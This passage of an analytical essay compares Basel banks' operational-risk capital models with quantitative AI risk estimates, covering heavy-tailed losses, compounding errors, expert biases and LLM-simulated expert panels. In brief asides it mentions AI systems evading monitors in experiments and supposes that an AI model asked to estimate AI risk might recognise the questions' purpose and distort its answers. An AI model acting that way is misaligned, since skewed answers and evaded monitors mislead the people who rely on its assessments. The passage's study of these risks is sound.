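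Companies' own safety frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds. The company commits to applying certain safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous ability. Murray and colleagues object that a company cannot know how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they are sufficient, if it never estimates that risk. But the threshold approach requires fewer guesses. A company can test whether its model solves a difficult hacking task without knowing how many criminal groups exist or what an average victim loses.

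Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Some researchers have proposed attaching probabilities to the claims in such an argument. Each claim then needs a high probability, because confidence in the conclusion falls as the number of claims grows. If an argument depends on ten independent claims, each held with 99% confidence, it supports its conclusion with only about 90% confidence.

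Aviation has a much more explicit numerical standard. Murray and colleagues cite US Federal Aviation Administration guidance that requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Formal standards for AI are less developed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most were written for narrow systems, before general-purpose models became widespread, and that emerging frontier practices often conflict with established risk management.

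A regulator that wanted a numerical limit for AI would also have to decide how far to trust the available models. Murray and colleagues hope their method will eventually help set such limits, but for now they advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as those that show which defences to strengthen first or which uncertain inputs deserve more research.

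## Can a model estimate disasters that have hardly ever happened?

Banks could use their loss records to estimate ordinary losses, but not the one-in-a-thousand-year loss that the AMA required them to estimate. AI modellers have even less evidence for estimating catastrophes. They can divide a harm into steps and measure some of them, but the errors in their estimates of the other steps multiply.

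### A few losses decide the result

For the Basel Committee's 2008 exercise, 119 banks reported 10.6 million losses worth €59.6 billion. The 20 largest losses made up 29.5% of the total value. They averaged about €880 million each, while the others averaged about €4,000. At least 99 of the 119 banks reported none of these 20 losses. Most banks' records stopped in December 2007 or March 2008, before the worst of the financial crisis.

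A bank with no such loss had to infer its probability from smaller ones. The bank in the earlier example has ten losses a year above €1 million, and their sizes follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.5. With ten years of records, it would have about 100 losses. The standard error of its estimated index would then be 1.5/√100, or 0.15, so the 95% range would run from about 1.2 to 1.8. The correct capital figure is €464 million, but a careful bank with complete records could calculate anything from €167 million, using an index of 1.8, to €2.15 billion, using an index of 1.2, which is a thirteenfold range.

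More data would help only slowly. To get a 95% range within a factor of two of the correct figure, the bank would need about 300 losses, or 30 years of records. To get within 10%, it would need about 16,000 losses, or 1,600 years. These figures assume that the losses follow a Pareto curve, which the bank can't know.

The range comes from applying the standard error formula to 100 losses, though the formula is strictly valid only for large samples. Larsen (2015), in *Operational Risk Models and Maximum Likelihood Estimation Error for Small Sample-Sizes*, tested how well it works on smaller ones at Deutsche Bank by drawing many samples from a known curve and refitting the curve to each. For the Pareto and lognormal, the formula described the errors well even in very small samples. It did worse for the Weibull and for a flexible four-parameter curve, which also needed far more data to give a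 stable capital figure. Larsen adds that local regulators had begun asking for separate models of individual legal entities, which split each bank's few large losses into even smaller sets.

### Fragile fits and inflated averages

Ames, Schuermann and Scott (2015) give an example in *Bank Capital for Operational Risk*, using disguised data from one category of loss at a US bank. The bank fitted a lognormal curve, which has one parameter for the typical size of a loss and another for the spread. A smaller typical size with a wider spread can produce almost the same large losses, so many pairs of values fitted the data about equally well. Depending on the pair, the bank needed $500 million, $1 billion or $5 billion of capital. This single example comes from the consultancy where two of the three worked, though they say such cases were all too common.

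Statisticians often stabilise a fit by removing outliers or giving them less weight. Ames and colleagues point out that in operational risk the outliers may be the most informative observations, so a bank had to choose between an unstable model and one that made less use of those observations. One bank's outlier could also disturb other banks' models through shared data. For example, penalties for rigging LIBOR could raise the modelled capital of a bank that had no part in setting the rate. Because the shared records were anonymous, that bank would struggle to prove that the penalties were irrelevant to it.

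As one remedy, they suggest that regulators specify the shape of the severity curve and banks estimate only its scale. A common shape would make banks' figures stable and comparable, but not necessarily correct. In the Pareto example, fixing the index at 1.5 would leave the yearly number of losses as the only unknown, and the 95% range for capital would shrink to about €400–520 million. But if the right index were 1.3, the correct figure would be about €1.2 billion, and every bank with this risk would hold far too little capital.

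Errors in the index don't cancel out either. If the true index is 1.5, estimates of 1.2 and 1.8 are equally far off, but their capital figures average about €1.16 billion, two and a half times the correct amount. Capital rises faster and faster as the index falls, so underestimating the index adds more capital than overestimating it by the same amount removes (an instance of Jensen's inequality).

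Opdyke measured the effect in a simulation where the true capital figure was $391 million. The average of 1,000 estimates was $640 million, and their standard deviation was more than $834 million. The simulated losses were independent and all came from the same distribution, so real data would probably have given worse results. Opdyke proposed an adjustment that removes nearly all of the bias and some of the scatter, but a bank that uses it still can't tell whether its own estimate is high or low.

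An upward bias is consistent with the Basel Committee's complaint that the AMA left some banks with too little capital. When a few huge overestimates pull up the average, the median estimate can still be about right, in which case roughly half of all banks get a figure below the correct one.

### The choice of curve

All of this assumes that the bank has picked the right distribution for its losses. Dutta and Perry (2006), in *A Tale of Tails*, compared the usual distributions on the records of seven US institutions, each with at least 1,000 losses of $10,000 or more. The exponential, gamma and Weibull distributions fitted badly at almost every institution. Several others passed the statistical tests but gave absurd capital estimates, sometimes above 100% of the institution's assets. The method from extreme value theory fitted the losses at most of the institutions but produced a reasonable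 estimate for the whole firm at only two of the seven.

Dutta and Perry had more success with the g-and-h distribution, a four-parameter family that can approximate many other distributions. It fitted the losses at all seven institutions and gave a median capital estimate of 0.79% of assets. They concluded that operational risk can be modelled, and hoped that supervisors and banks could use a common benchmark.

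That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because one of their criteria for a good model was a realistic capital figure, which they took to mean less than 3% of assets. It is sensible to reject a model that implies a bank should hold more capital than it has assets, but if a modeller selects curves partly because their answers are plausible, those answers aren't independent evidence of the risk. Their stronger evidence is that the g-and-h results were consistent across seven quite different institutions.

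Estimates from expert scenarios still depended on the choice of curve. The typical bank's 1-in-1,000-year scenario loss of €194 million depended partly on the lognormal curves that the Basel Committee had fitted. The matching 1-in-100-year loss was €88 million. If losses beyond that point followed a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.5, the 1-in-1,000-year loss would be about €408 million.

Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, in *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*, singled out curves with an infinite average, such as a Pareto with an index of 1 or less. With such a curve, the average of the recorded losses never settles on a fixed value, because sooner or later a new loss far exceeds the earlier ones. The bank in the example would need €10 billion of capital at an index of 1 and €100 billion at 0.8.

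*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) calls such curves useful for catastrophic and operational risks. They can also arise from simple calculations. If you pick a random number between 0 and 1 and divide 1 by it, the result has an infinite mean. A fitted index below 1 may therefore describe losses reasonably well over the range a bank has seen, but it is a poor basis for a capital figure far outside that range.

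### How much data would be enough?

*Quantifying Regulatory Capital for Operational Risk*, by Embrechts, Furrer and Kaufmann, uses simulations to estimate how many losses a bank would need to estimate the 99.9th percentile of a single loss. The bank fits a tail to the largest tenth of its losses. It needs about 250 losses if they are lognormal, about 1,000 if they follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 2, and about 2,000 if the index is 1.

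They describe these figures as a best case, because every simulated loss was independent and came from the same distribution. The AMA's target was also harder to estimate, since for a bank with ten losses a year it was roughly the 99.99th percentile of a single loss.

For some risks, banks could never collect the data they needed, however long they waited. Embrechts and colleagues distinguish repetitive losses, such as settlement and booking errors, from non-repetitive ones, such as the fraud that destroyed Barings. Banks could model repetitive losses with ordinary insurance methods. Non-repetitive losses were the ones that could bankrupt a bank, and for these Embrechts and colleagues thought that better control of the sources of loss would help more than a capital figure.

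In *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data*, Cope, Mignola and colleagues asked whether banks could meet the 99.9% standard with the internal and external data they had. They judged many of the measurement and validation problems "insurmountable" and proposed changing the rules.

### Why a bank could never confirm its figure

Validation means checking a model against evidence that the modeller did not use to build it. A year or two of trading provides that evidence for a daily market risk model. Gathering it for a 1-in-1,000-year figure would take longer than any bank has existed.

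If the figure is correct, and the chance of exceeding it is 1 in 1,000 a year, a bank has a 95% chance of going 50 years without exceeding it. If the true chance is ten times higher, at 1 in 100 a year, the bank still has a 61% chance of doing so. A supervisor would need about 3,000 years without a breach to be 95% confident that the annual probability is no higher than 1 in 1,000.

An early breach would be strong evidence against the model, but the supervisor would get that evidence from the loss that the capital was supposed to cover.

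Pooling data from many banks shortens the wait by less than the number of banks suggests, because one cause can hit many of them at once. Ames and colleagues give the example of poor mortgage lending before the financial crisis, a single widespread practice that led to many legal claims.

Supervisors could instead have tested a lower percentile. A bank's annual losses should exceed their 90th percentile about once a decade, which is often enough to check within a career. But a model could pass that test and still be wrong about the 99.9th percentile, which determined capital. Two Pareto distributions with indices of 1.2 and 1.8 and the same 90th percentile differ by a factor of more than three at the 99.9th.

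### Can AI incidents serve as loss data?

An AI modeller has no past catastrophes to fit a curve to, and their absence is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If a kind of disaster doesn't happen in four years, and its rate is constant, the modeller can rule out with 95% confidence only rates above about 0.75 a year. Four years without a disaster would be quite consistent with a rate of one a decade. Carpenter and colleagues call the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem".

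Records of smaller AI incidents could in principle serve the same purpose as a bank's loss records. So far they are a poor substitute, because disclosure is recent and selective. Banks had the same problem with losses collected from newspapers. Ames and colleagues note that few banks rush to publicise bad news, and that large, notorious losses are more likely to become public. Banks responded by pooling fuller records through ORX, which by early 2015 had about 350,000 losses from 65 firms. No comparable pool seems to exist for harm from AI.

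Selective disclosure can badly distort estimates of the tail. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI incidents costing more than $1 million follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.5, so that 3.2% of them cost more than $10 million. The public learns of 80% of the incidents above $10 million but only 20% of the smaller ones. The larger incidents then make up 11.6% of disclosed cases, and a modeller who treats that share as the true one will infer an index of about 0.94. The inferred distribution has an infinite average, although the true average is finite. If companies hid their worst incidents instead, the modeller would underestimate the share of large incidents.

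Incident records also need agreed categories. Ziosi and colleagues find a growing number of competing lists of AI harms, while most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A single official list would not settle how to classify every incident. Banks had one, and Ames and colleagues could still ask whether rigging LIBOR was internal fraud or a bad business practice. The choice mattered because a large loss might barely affect a bank's required capital in one category and greatly increase it in another. According to Carpenter and colleagues, medicine took over a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems needed to count the harms of drugs.

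Better reporting would therefore be useful, but mostly for learning about common harms and near misses. To extrapolate from AI-assisted fraud to an AI-assisted epidemic, a modeller would have to assume that both follow the same statistical distribution. There is little reason to assume this, because they involve different people, skills and safeguards. A bank that used its booking errors to estimate the chance of another collapse like that of Barings made the same mistake.

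### Does dividing the harm into steps solve the problem?

Advocates of AI risk models can reasonably reply that although the catastrophe has never happened, people have carried out or tested many of the steps that would lead to it.

The reply is partly right. SaferAI could compare the baseline of its ransomware model with an outside estimate of ransom payments. Researchers can also test a step by experiment. In a 2024 RAND exercise that Carpenter and colleagues describe, teams acting as attackers planned a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. Language models have improved greatly since then. Still, the exercise measured one step, and banks could not get even that for a 1-in-1,000-year loss.

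Multiplying the probabilities of the steps together compounds the errors in them. Suppose a path has six steps and the estimate for each could be too high or too low by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the combined error is a factor of 2^√6, or about 5.5. A best estimate of 1 in 10,000 then means anything between about 1 in 55,000 and 1 in 1,800. If the errors all go the same way, the combined error is a factor of 2⁶, or 64, and the range widens to between 1 in 640,000 and about 1 in 156.

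Even a modest correlation between the errors makes the combined error much larger. If each pair of errors has a correlation of r, the combined error is a factor of 2^√(6 + 30r), which is about 15 when r is 0.3 and about 24 when r is 0.5. If an expert who guesses the overall probability directly would be wrong by a factor of 10, splitting the problem into six steps is more accurate only when r is below about 0.17.

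The correlation is probably higher than that. The same experts often estimate every step, and an expert who overrates AI's usefulness to criminals at one step will probably do so at the others. In SaferAI's ransomware model, several steps also depend on the same benchmark. If that benchmark is a poor guide to what criminals can do, all of those estimates will be wrong together.

Sometimes the errors are smaller, because a probability can't exceed 1. The nine steps in the ransomware model have baseline probabilities between 50% and about 90%, so none could be too low by more than a factor of 2, and for most the limit is much lower. If each were wrong by 10%, the combined error would be about 33% with independent errors and a factor of 2.4 with identical ones. Large errors are possible in steps with small probabilities and in quantities such as the number of attackers, and catastrophe models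 tend to contain more of both.

Measuring the easy steps also does little to narrow the overall estimate if a hard one remains. If five steps are known exactly and a sixth is uncertain by a factor of 10, the result is still uncertain by a factor of 10. For a biological attack, a laboratory study might measure how much an AI model helps with a procedure, but nobody can run a trial to measure how many people would want to attempt an attack.

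Multiplying the average success rates for each step can give the wrong answer even when every average is correct. Suppose 10% of attackers are skilled and succeed at each of six steps 90% of the time, while the rest succeed about 23% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 30%, and 0.3⁶ is about 0.07%. But about 53% of the skilled attackers complete all six steps, so the true proportion of successful attacks is about 5.3%, or 73 times as high. To avoid this error, the modeller must estimate how likely each step is for attackers who have already completed the previous ones. The banks' experts found these conditional probabilities hard to assess.

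### Which estimates could anyone check?

Estimates of frequent, moderate harms are the easiest to test. The ransomware model implies 128 successful attacks a year without AI and, using the most likely values, about 284 with the AI of October 2025. If attacks are independent, chance alone would usually change the lower number by no more than about 17%, so a complete count of attacks could reveal the predicted rise within a year. The count would test the predicted total but not how much of it AI caused, because nobody can observe how many attacks would have happened that year without AI. A trial that compares people with and without access to an AI model can test part of AI's effect.

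Engineered epidemics are at the other extreme. Suppose AI doubles the yearly probability of one from 0.1% to 0.2%. The chance of seeing none in 20 years would fall only from about 98% to 96%, so a regulator could learn almost nothing from experience about whether the probability had doubled. Loss of control is similar, though researchers can test some of the steps that could lead to it. They can measure how often an AI system evades a monitor in an experiment, but not how often evasion would end in catastrophe.

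The choice of output also matters. For the Pareto example, the table shows how much different outputs vary across the 95% range for the index after ten years of records. The last two rows show the effect of a new control that halves the number of losses.

| Output | Index 1.2 | Index 1.5 | Index 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | €60 million | €30 million | €22.5 million |
| Capital at the 99.9th percentile | €2.15 billion | €464 million | €167 million |
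| Fall in expected loss from the control | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Fall in capital from the control | 44% | 37% | 32% |

The expected loss varies by a factor of 2.7, while the percentile varies by a factor of 13. So AI risk modelers are probably right to report expected harm, as SaferAI does, instead of the banks' extreme percentile.

Expected values lose this advantage when the tail is heavy enough. With a Pareto index of 0.8, the average loss is infinite unless the modeller sets a maximum. Raising that maximum from €1 billion to €1 trillion raises the average from about €16 million to about €75 million, so most of the result depends on a guess about the worst possible case. A bank can use its own size as the maximum, but harm to society has no such obvious limit, so an expected value for AI catastrophes may depend mainly on how the modeller values the very worst ones.

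Estimates of relative change are the easiest to defend, because the factors a new control doesn't affect cancel out. If a safeguard affects only one step in a chain of six, and its effect is uncertain by a factor of 2, the relative change in risk is also uncertain by a factor of 2, rather than the 5.5 or 64 for the whole chain. A developer can use such an estimate to choose between two safeguards even if the total risk is almost unknown. However, the other factors no longer cancel if attackers respond by switching to another route. A relative change also can't show whether a model is safe enough to release, because a safeguard that halves the risk leaves an intolerable danger if the risk was 1 in 10, and may not have been needed if it was 1 in 10 million.

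## Can expert judgement make up for missing data?

Expert judgement can make up for some of the missing data, because experts know things about controls, criminals and technology that no loss record contains. But their estimates also contain errors, and nobody can tell how large those errors are without outcomes to compare the estimates with. Banks had this problem in their scenario workshops, and AI modellers, who have fewer experts to ask, have it in most of their inputs.

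### Five biases in the loss workshop

In its 2008 survey of 42 AMA banks, the Basel Committee asked which of five biases each bank explicitly addressed when developing scenarios. The rogue-trader workshop described earlier illustrates how each bias can affect an estimate. Its experts expected a serious case once in 20 years, with a typical loss of €20 million and a severe loss of €200 million. These estimates gave a capital figure of about €355 million.

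- **Overconfidence (40% of banks addressed it).** People draw firm conclusions from few observations. The experts have seen no rogue trader in eight years, so they say once in 50 years instead of once in 20. Yet if the true rate were once in 20 years, eight quiet years in a row would still have a 67% chance. The capital figure falls to €200 million.
- **Motivational bias (33%).** Someone has an interest in the answer. The head of trading knows that a high figure will count against the desk, and puts the severe loss at €50 million. Capital falls to about €63 million.
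- **Availability (31%).** Recent or personal experience makes an event seem more common. A competitor announced a trading fraud last month, and the experts now say once in five years. Capital rises to about €736 million.
- **Anchoring (26%).** People start from a number they have just seen and adjust it too little. The background pack mentions a €40 million case, and the experts raise the severe loss only to €100 million. Capital falls to about €149 million. The Committee warned that anchoring typically makes extreme estimates, such as a 99.9th percentile, too low.
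- **Partition dependence (26%).** The answer depends on how the form divides up the possibilities, because people drift towards giving each box an equal share. Suppose an expert believes that 12.5% of serious cases cost more than €100 million, but drifts a quarter of the way towards equal shares. With three size ranges, one of them above €100 million, the answer is about 18%. If the form splits that top range in two, it is about 22%. The Committee noted that even experts in probability show this effect.

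With these invented errors, the capital figure ranges from €63 million to €736 million. Some errors raise it and others lower it, so a bank could not correct for them by adding a fixed margin.

No more than 17 of the 42 banks addressed any one bias. Practice also varied by region. Six of the ten North American banks addressed anchoring, but only two of the 20 European banks did. The survey asked whether banks addressed each bias, not whether their methods worked, so even these figures may overstate how well the banks dealt with bias.

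### Comparing scenarios with later losses

Basel II required banks to check their scenarios against actual losses over time, but this is nearly impossible for a single scenario. The workshop's estimates imply a rogue-trading loss above €200 million once in 400 years, so the bank learns almost nothing from a decade without one.

A bank with many scenarios can do better by testing them together. If it has 100 independent scenarios, each with a severe loss that the experts expect to be exceeded once in 400 years, it should see about 2.5 such losses in a decade if the experts are right, and about ten if they have underestimated the frequencies fourfold. The chance of seeing six or more is only 4% in the first case but 93% in the second. The test can't identify which scenarios are wrong, and it is weaker if one cause can trigger several of them. But a bank could have used it to check whether its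 workshops were generally too optimistic.

A bank can run this test only if it keeps its original estimates. Thirty-one of the 42 banks updated their scenarios between regular reviews after a major loss. Updating is sensible for managing risk, but a bank that overwrites the old estimate can no longer test it.

### Challenge, Delphi rounds and weighting by performance

Banks relied mainly on independent challenge to check their scenarios. Besides the reviews by risk control and audit described earlier, 32 of the 42 banks compared scenarios with the experience or expertise of their staff, and 18 asked business peers to review them. The Committee observed that the operational risk staff who reviewed the data often also helped run the scenario process. Reviewers who chose a workshop's questions are unlikely to notice problems with those questions.

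Murray and colleagues ran a small test of expert challenge while developing SaferAI's method. They falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and sent all twelve to a cybersecurity expert for review. The expert objected to all three false ones. This is encouraging, though a reviewer who catches only 40% of such errors would still catch three out of three about 6% of the time. Planted errors are also easier to catch if they contradict something the reviewer already knows. On a question where nobody has evidence, a false estimate may look as reasonable as a true one. SaferAI's later cyber study also raises the concern that a reviewer who receives a finished model may anchor on its numbers.

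The Delphi method is designed to draw on a group's knowledge without letting its most senior or talkative member decide the answer. Its core principles are repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction (*Scalable Delphi*, 2026). SaferAI uses a variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which experts estimate alone, discuss the results and then estimate again. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguities and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree at the end. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which such discussion made answers more accurate. In the paper's pilot study, one expert first answered 75% to a question on which the other six had said between 25% and 35%, then changed the answer to 30% after the discussion.

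Calibration questions test whether experts' ranges are wide enough. Each expert gives 90% ranges for quantities whose true values the organiser knows or will soon learn. A well-calibrated expert's ranges contain the true value about nine times out of ten. An expert whose ranges contain only four of ten true values is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly in about one in 7,000 such tests. Ranges that are too narrow can make the capital figure far too low, as in the rogue-trader scenario.

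Cooke's 1991 method uses such questions to weight experts. Experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every question. A calibration score measures how well the true values match those percentiles, and an information score rewards narrow ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts with very poor calibration can get a weight of zero. Experts therefore gain nothing by giving very wide ranges that always contain the true value, or very narrow ones that usually miss it.

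The weights are useful only if skill on the test questions carries over to the real question. A bank can find test questions about similar frauds when it asks about a common one, but for an AI catastrophe the organiser may have to use questions about past cyberattacks or benchmark results. Someone who knows those subjects well may still misjudge how a terrorist group would use an AI model.

SaferAI gave its experts simple calibration exercises but did not weight their judgements by performance. Touzet and colleagues, also from SaferAI, list scalable, calibrated expert judgement among the priorities for future research.

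Even with equal weights, the way of averaging matters when experts disagree about a rare event. If one expert puts the probability at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000, the ordinary average is about 1 in 200, which is close to the higher estimate. The geometric average is 1 in 1,000, which is a tenth of the higher estimate and ten times the lower one. The choice of average therefore changes the pooled risk by a factor of about five.

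### Seven experts on one step of a cyberattack

Some AI risk estimates rest on the judgement of only a few experts. For the pilot study, Murray and colleagues invited 20 specialists in AI and cybersecurity. Eleven accepted, and seven answered throughout. The researchers then left out the answers of two who had misunderstood the question.

The experts estimated the probability that a cybercrime group that had already tricked its way into a large company would succeed in developing and deploying malware. They were given a baseline of 25% without AI, taken from professional forecasters in another study. They worked through five tasks from the Cybench benchmark in order of difficulty. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, the experts read a description and estimated the probability, assuming that the task was the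 hardest the AI model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

Participants estimated the probability of success at 30–35% for the AI models of early 2025 and at 40–65% for a model able to solve the hardest tasks. Some said that the questions' rising order of difficulty had nudged them to raise their estimate each time, which may explain part of the increase.

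The researchers had split the experts into two groups, which reached different conclusions. On the fourth task, three experts in Group A started at 40%, 55% and 60%, and finished at 55%, 60% and 60%. Two in Group B started at 32% and 35%, and both finished at 33%. Discussion brought the members of each group closer together, but the gap between the groups' averages widened from about 18 percentage points to 25. If the researchers had run only one group, they would have seen reassuring agreement and had no sign that another group would disagree.

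### Does the benchmark task matter to the attack?

Group B gave low estimates because it objected to the method. Cybench tasks are isolated puzzles, whereas criminals who develop malware have to deal with many connected problems at once. Group B thought an AI model could solve hard puzzles and still add very little to a criminal's chance of success, especially since few criminals know how to use such a model well. Group A replied, in effect, that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that can solve hard problems for them would help a lot.

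Murray and colleagues largely accept the objection. They call the distance between a test result and its real-world meaning the "inference gap", and concede that more puzzles of the same kind would not close it. Instead they recommend combining tests that have different weaknesses, studying why experts disagree about a test's relevance, and running uplift studies, which compare people working with and without AI. They also see some value in the experts' disagreement, because it shows that the greatest uncertainty may be about what the measurements mean.

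This is a fair answer, but it leaves the published percentages without much support. The researchers suggest treating Group B's estimates as a conservative lower bound, which goes too far. A low estimate could still be too high, because AI might give some attackers no help or even slow them down.

In SaferAI's later method, experts consider the broader abilities a model would need to solve a benchmark task, rather than whether the task itself is useful to a criminal. This makes the benchmark more relevant but requires a larger guess. Uplift studies can't always replace that guess, because nobody could run a realistic trial with a state's best hackers attacking real espionage targets.

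Some of the disagreement may have arisen simply because experts made different unstated assumptions and so estimated different things. During the pilot, they asked how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI model could solve the task every time or only once.

### Nine experts and fifty estimates each

For the larger cyber study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Their ransomware model had ten quantities to estimate at five levels of AI capability, so a full set was 50 estimates per expert in each of two rounds. Each estimate needed a range and reasons. The researchers reduced the load by skipping steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success. The process was still too much work to repeat, and the human panel covered only one of the nine scenarios.

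The researchers checked whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range, unless they know something the others don't. For an expert who did this consistently, the correlation between distance from the group average and width of range would be close to 1. The actual correlations averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts took almost no account of the disagreement. The test measures humility rather than accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong.

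Experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Estimates of quantities vary more partly because a probability can't rise above 100%, while an estimate of damage has no upper limit. A few high estimates then dominate the result. In the human panel's simulation, the average total harm was higher than at least three-quarters of the individual results.

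One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks, and may have been careless or may have thought the benchmark had no bearing on that part of the attack.

### Language models in place of experts

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI relied on five experts simulated by the same language model. On the ransomware scenario, where it could compare the two panels, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences compound because the risk model multiplies the quantities together, and in some cases the human panel's estimate of the increase in total harm was more than ten times the simulated panel's.

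It is unclear which panel was more accurate. The simulated experts resembled the more cautious humans in earlier tests, and the researchers acknowledge that their results for total risk may be systematically too low. If so, the same error probably affects all eight scenarios that had no human panel.

The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because personas that share one model's training are likely to share many of its mistakes. When the errors of n experts have a correlation of r, averaging them is only as good as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent experts. For illustration, five personas with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent experts, while nine people with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 2.6.

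Other results suggest that the language model did not reason about uncertainty as people do. The human panel's estimates developed heavier tails as the hypothetical AI became more capable, whereas the simulated panel's showed no clear pattern. The simulated experts sometimes estimated less uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, even though they were told that a model able to solve the harder task could also solve the easier one. The researchers' ranking of the tasks may partly explain this. A second round of estimates improves the answers in most human Delphi studies, but it did not in early experiments with the simulated panel.

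SaferAI tested the language model before relying on it. The model's estimates changed sensibly when the researchers made the attackers stronger or the defences better, and uplift estimates based on two benchmarks of similar skills differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. One cybersecurity expert also reviewed every uplift value for implausible results. These checks can reveal incoherence, but coherent estimates can still be wrong by a factor of ten. Newer language models may well estimate more accurately, but closer agreement with nine people's opinions would not prove that they do.

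*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed these alternatives. Some were sceptical of simulated experts, but many wanted to test them because so few people understand both AI and a particular danger. The paper also warns of circularity, because an AI model that estimates AI risk may share the blind spots of the systems it assesses. A more capable model might also recognise the purpose of the questions and distort its answers.

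### Why a good forecasting record is not enough

Another option is to ask superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on general forecasting questions. SaferAI already used them to lead its discussions and question the experts' reasoning. Participants in the 2026 workshop thought superforecasters could compete with specialists on some estimates, but left open whether they could judge how much an AI model helps with one step of a cyberattack. Jackson and colleagues add that language models may match or exceed people at some kinds of forecasting. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares the two, had not yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

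A strong record on such questions shows that a forecaster weighs news sensibly, knows how often things usually happen and avoids wild claims. But it is weak evidence that the forecaster can tell a 1 in 1,000 danger from a 1 in 10,000 one, because the usual scoring methods give both estimates almost the same score.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the error adds an average penalty of (p − q)². Saying 49% when the truth is 50% adds 0.0001. Saying 1 in 10,000 when the truth is 1 in 1,000 adds about 0.0000008, less than a hundredth as much. A forecaster could therefore have the best score in a group while underestimating the probability of every catastrophe tenfold.

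A logarithmic score penalizes that error more heavily, but only when the event happens. Each time it doesn't, the forecaster who says 1 in 10,000 scores slightly better than the one who correctly says 1 in 1,000. Over 20 such questions, there is a 98% chance that none of the events happens and the worse forecaster finishes ahead.

Forecasters also improve by finding out where they went wrong. They get that feedback within months on elections or company results, and usually have plenty of precedents to draw on. For an engineered epidemic, they may see neither feedback nor a precedent in their lifetimes. Language models have the same difficulty, and answering many ordinary questions doesn't remove it.

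The best available test is probably to have experts, forecasters and language models predict the results of experiments that resemble parts of the catastrophe. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before cybersecurity uplift studies begin and then compare them with the results. Such studies could also provide the test questions that Cooke's method needs. Someone who correctly predicted how much AI helped novices in ten trials would deserve extra weight when estimating the steps those trials resemble, but not when estimating how many people would want to carry out an attack.

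## Can the number be trusted when the regulated firm builds the model?

Banks chose most of the assumptions in their AMA models, and a low figure saved them money. Reasonable-looking choices could change the result several-fold. There is good evidence that banks understated credit risk when they used their own models, but the evidence for operational risk is less direct. AI developers would have at least as much freedom to choose assumptions, and sometimes a stronger reason to choose ones that lower the estimate.

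### The same losses, different capital

The models of the 42 AMA banks in the Basel Committee's 2008 survey had from one to more than 3,000 risk categories. The table shows how such choices affect the bank from the earlier example, which has ten losses a year above €1 million and a capital figure of €464 million.

| Choice | Practice among the 42 banks | Capital in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of categories | One to more than 3,000 | Eight equal categories, added up: €928 million |
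| Dependence between categories | Twelve banks did not model it, and the rest used various methods | Eight independent categories: €464 million |
| Severity curve | At least nine types | Lognormal instead of Pareto: about €130 million |
| Size of a loss | Before or after recoveries | A fifth of every loss recovered: €371 million |

Splitting the losses into eight categories raises capital because the bank adds up the categories' separate requirements, which gives no credit for diversification. Each category has 1.25 losses a year and needs €116 million on its own. A bank with a single category treats all its losses as independent, so, as the Committee noted, having few categories tends to lower capital.

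Banks that modelled dependence usually arrived at a capital figure between full independence and the simple sum. In the Basel Committee's 2008 data exercise, the median difference was 8.3% above the first and 22.4% below the second. A bank at both medians could have raised its capital by about 40% by switching from independence to simple addition.

The lognormal curve in the table describes the part of each loss above €1 million and has the same median and 95th percentile as the Pareto curve. Only two or three of the bank's 50 recorded losses would exceed that percentile, so the bank could hardly tell from its data which curve was right.

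Even the loss records involved choices. Basel II did not define a gross loss or a recovery, so banks recorded similar events at different amounts. They also differed on when a lawsuit should enter the capital model. For the same loss history, combining the lowest options in the table gives about €104 million, while combining the highest gives €928 million, about nine times as much.

Some of the variety was legitimate. The Committee doubted that banks should all use the same kinds of severity curve, because business lines differ. But it thought the number of categories might reflect modellers' preferences as much as real differences in risk.

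For every loss of €100,000 or more in a year, the typical Japanese AMA bank had €87.0 million of capital and the typical North American one had €15.4 million. A supervisor who saw only this ratio could not tell whether the Japanese models were too cautious, the North American ones were too optimistic, or the loss records were incomplete. Six of the seven Japanese banks did not model dependence, compared with one of the ten in North America. Japanese banks also recorded far fewer losses for their size, and the Committee attributed their high ratio to limited loss experience.

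### Did banks choose the lower figure?

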